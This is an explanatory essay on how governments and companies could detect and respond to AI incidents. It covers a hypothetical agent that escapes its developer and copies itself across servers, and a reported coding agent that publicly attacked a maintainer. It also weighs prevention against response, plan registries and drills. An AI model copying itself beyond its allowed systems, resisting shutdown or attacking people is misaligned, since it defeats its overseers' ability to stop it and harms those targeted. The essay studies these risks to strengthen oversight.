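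Without the weights, the result depends on what "loss of control" means. If the developer knows which keys were stolen, it can disable every copy by cancelling them, so an alert seems right. If it doesn't know, it has arguably lost control, and the result becomes "escalate". The ten test cases don't settle this. In one, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Gomez and colleagues filed the case under loss of control but classed it as an alert, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or model.

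The answer also depends on who applies the criteria. Staff at the Brazilian university would see only an unfamiliar program using their processors, which could just as easily be mining cryptocurrency. They might rule out the incident at the first criterion, much as an alleged ricin plot in India was ruled out because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Only the developer can connect the three break-ins early, and it has the least to gain from reporting them. Gomez and Machado therefore stress working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* If one of the copies landed on a military network, the second criterion might exclude that part of the incident, depending on the country's own rules.

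Even when an incident clearly meets the criteria for escalation, the criteria don't specify whom the American authorities should call, how quickly, or who may switch off a server in Singapore at their request. These gaps would matter within hours. If the number of copies doubled every six hours, one copy would become 16 after a day and about 4,000 after three days.

A new treaty is unlikely to fill these gaps soon. Chatham House (2026), the London foreign affairs institute, considers international coordination nearly impossible at present because the United States and China both put national advantage first. It advises states and companies to prepare for a crisis that might change those priorities. It also suggests protocols that existing bodies could activate without waiting for governments to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could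 extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI, and a UN office for digital technology could write a protocol for cross-border AI incidents.

These protocols could put the right people in contact, though neither body could order a server shut down. For the escaped agent, a list of duty officers in each country, including someone who can reach the main cloud companies, would probably help more in the first day than any treaty could.

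### Prevention or response

Governments and companies have limited money and staff, and response competes with prevention for both. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that additional effort would now do more good in response. Existing policies concentrate on preventing failures, but even prevention that works 99% of the time will eventually fail. Few people have worked on how organisations should coordinate after a failure. Mengesha attributes this partly to incentives, since a company that builds response capacity pays the whole cost while everybody shares the benefit.

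RAND, an American research organisation, lends some support to this view. It argues that the ability to withstand and recover from AI failures matters more as they become more severe and spread more easily.

One objection is that some failures leave nothing to respond to. For cases in which nobody could regain control, Gruetzemacher therefore recommends only work done beforehand. Mengesha accepts part of this objection and agrees that prevention matters more overall for risks to humanity's survival. Mengesha's claim is only about where extra effort would achieve the most.

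A made-up example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose there is a 2% chance this year of a failure that would do $100 billion of harm. Responders could still influence some of the possible failures, and at present they would avert a tenth of the expected harm from those. A government can spend its next $30 million on either prevention or response. Spending it on prevention would cut the chance of failure from 2% to 1.9%. Spending it on response would let responders avert three-tenths of the harm they can influence, instead of one-tenth.

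| Share of expected harm that responders could influence | Harm averted by spending on response | Harm averted by spending on prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Half | $200 million | $95 million |
| A tenth | $40 million | $99 million |

The two choices do equally well when the share is about a quarter, but nobody knows the real share. People who mainly fear an AI system that hides and can never be removed will estimate it at close to zero, while those who mainly fear blackouts, epidemics and agents like the ones in July will estimate it much higher.

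The share isn't fixed, either. An agent that is manageable with one copy abroad may not be with 4,000. Quick detection and a working stop switch can therefore keep a failure small enough to respond to, and it hardly matters whether they are budgeted as prevention or response. There is a good case for extra spending on these measures and on cheap ones such as contact lists, but a much weaker case for taking money from research on whether models can be trusted.

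Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, which might include a model that has copied itself out of its developer's systems but failed to make itself smarter. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. For the escaped model, it might find that the developer was relying on a cloud company to switch off the servers, while the cloud company planned to wait for a court order.

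Honest and specific plans would be useful to have before an emergency, but they are hard to get. Mengesha suggests making companies post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when the trigger they had chosen was met. A company could protect its bond by choosing a trigger it never expected to meet, so outside experts would need the power to reject weak triggers. The plans would also have to be kept secure, because they would help an attacker or an AI agent trying to avoid being stopped.

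### What exercises can prove

A registry can show that two plans conflict, but somebody has to try a plan to find out whether it works. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario, and in a live drill they use the real systems. CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies in 2024 and used them to develop its playbook on sharing information.

Tabletop exercises are good at exposing confusion about roles. If the German official in the exercise doesn't know whom to call in Washington, everyone in the room finds out within minutes, and the remedy may cost nothing. Live drills can also find technical faults. A drill on a real training run might have exposed the faulty automatic shutdown at OpenAI before 20 September. Public health has gone further. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran an exercise across several countries to test how information and staff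 would move during an outbreak.

A successful exercise proves much less than a failed one. If a company holds ten surprise drills and stops the model in time in all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The drills would also have tested only situations that somebody had thought of.

A method from safety engineering can widen the range of mistakes that drills cover. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an AI agent working inside a developer to identify how each safety action could go wrong. Staff might fail to shut the agent down when it sends out secret data, shut it down when it has done nothing wrong, shut it down too late, or leave it off for too long. A typical drill tests only whether people manage to stop the model. A drill that also included false alarms and a decision about when to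 restart would be closer to what responders have to do in a real incident.

People in an exercise know that no money or lives are at stake, so their willingness to halt a popular model in a drill is weak evidence that they would do it in a real incident. A company could test this a little better by actually switching off its main model for an hour and accepting the losses. Rehearsing against an agent that is trying to stay running is harder, because a person playing the agent may not think of what it would do. A government that shares information freely in an exercise may also withhold it in a crisis that embarrasses it.

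Companies and governments could make their exercises more informative by letting outsiders choose the scenario and the day, and by publishing how long each step took and what failed. Without those details, nobody else can learn from Z.ai's drill, even if it was excellent.
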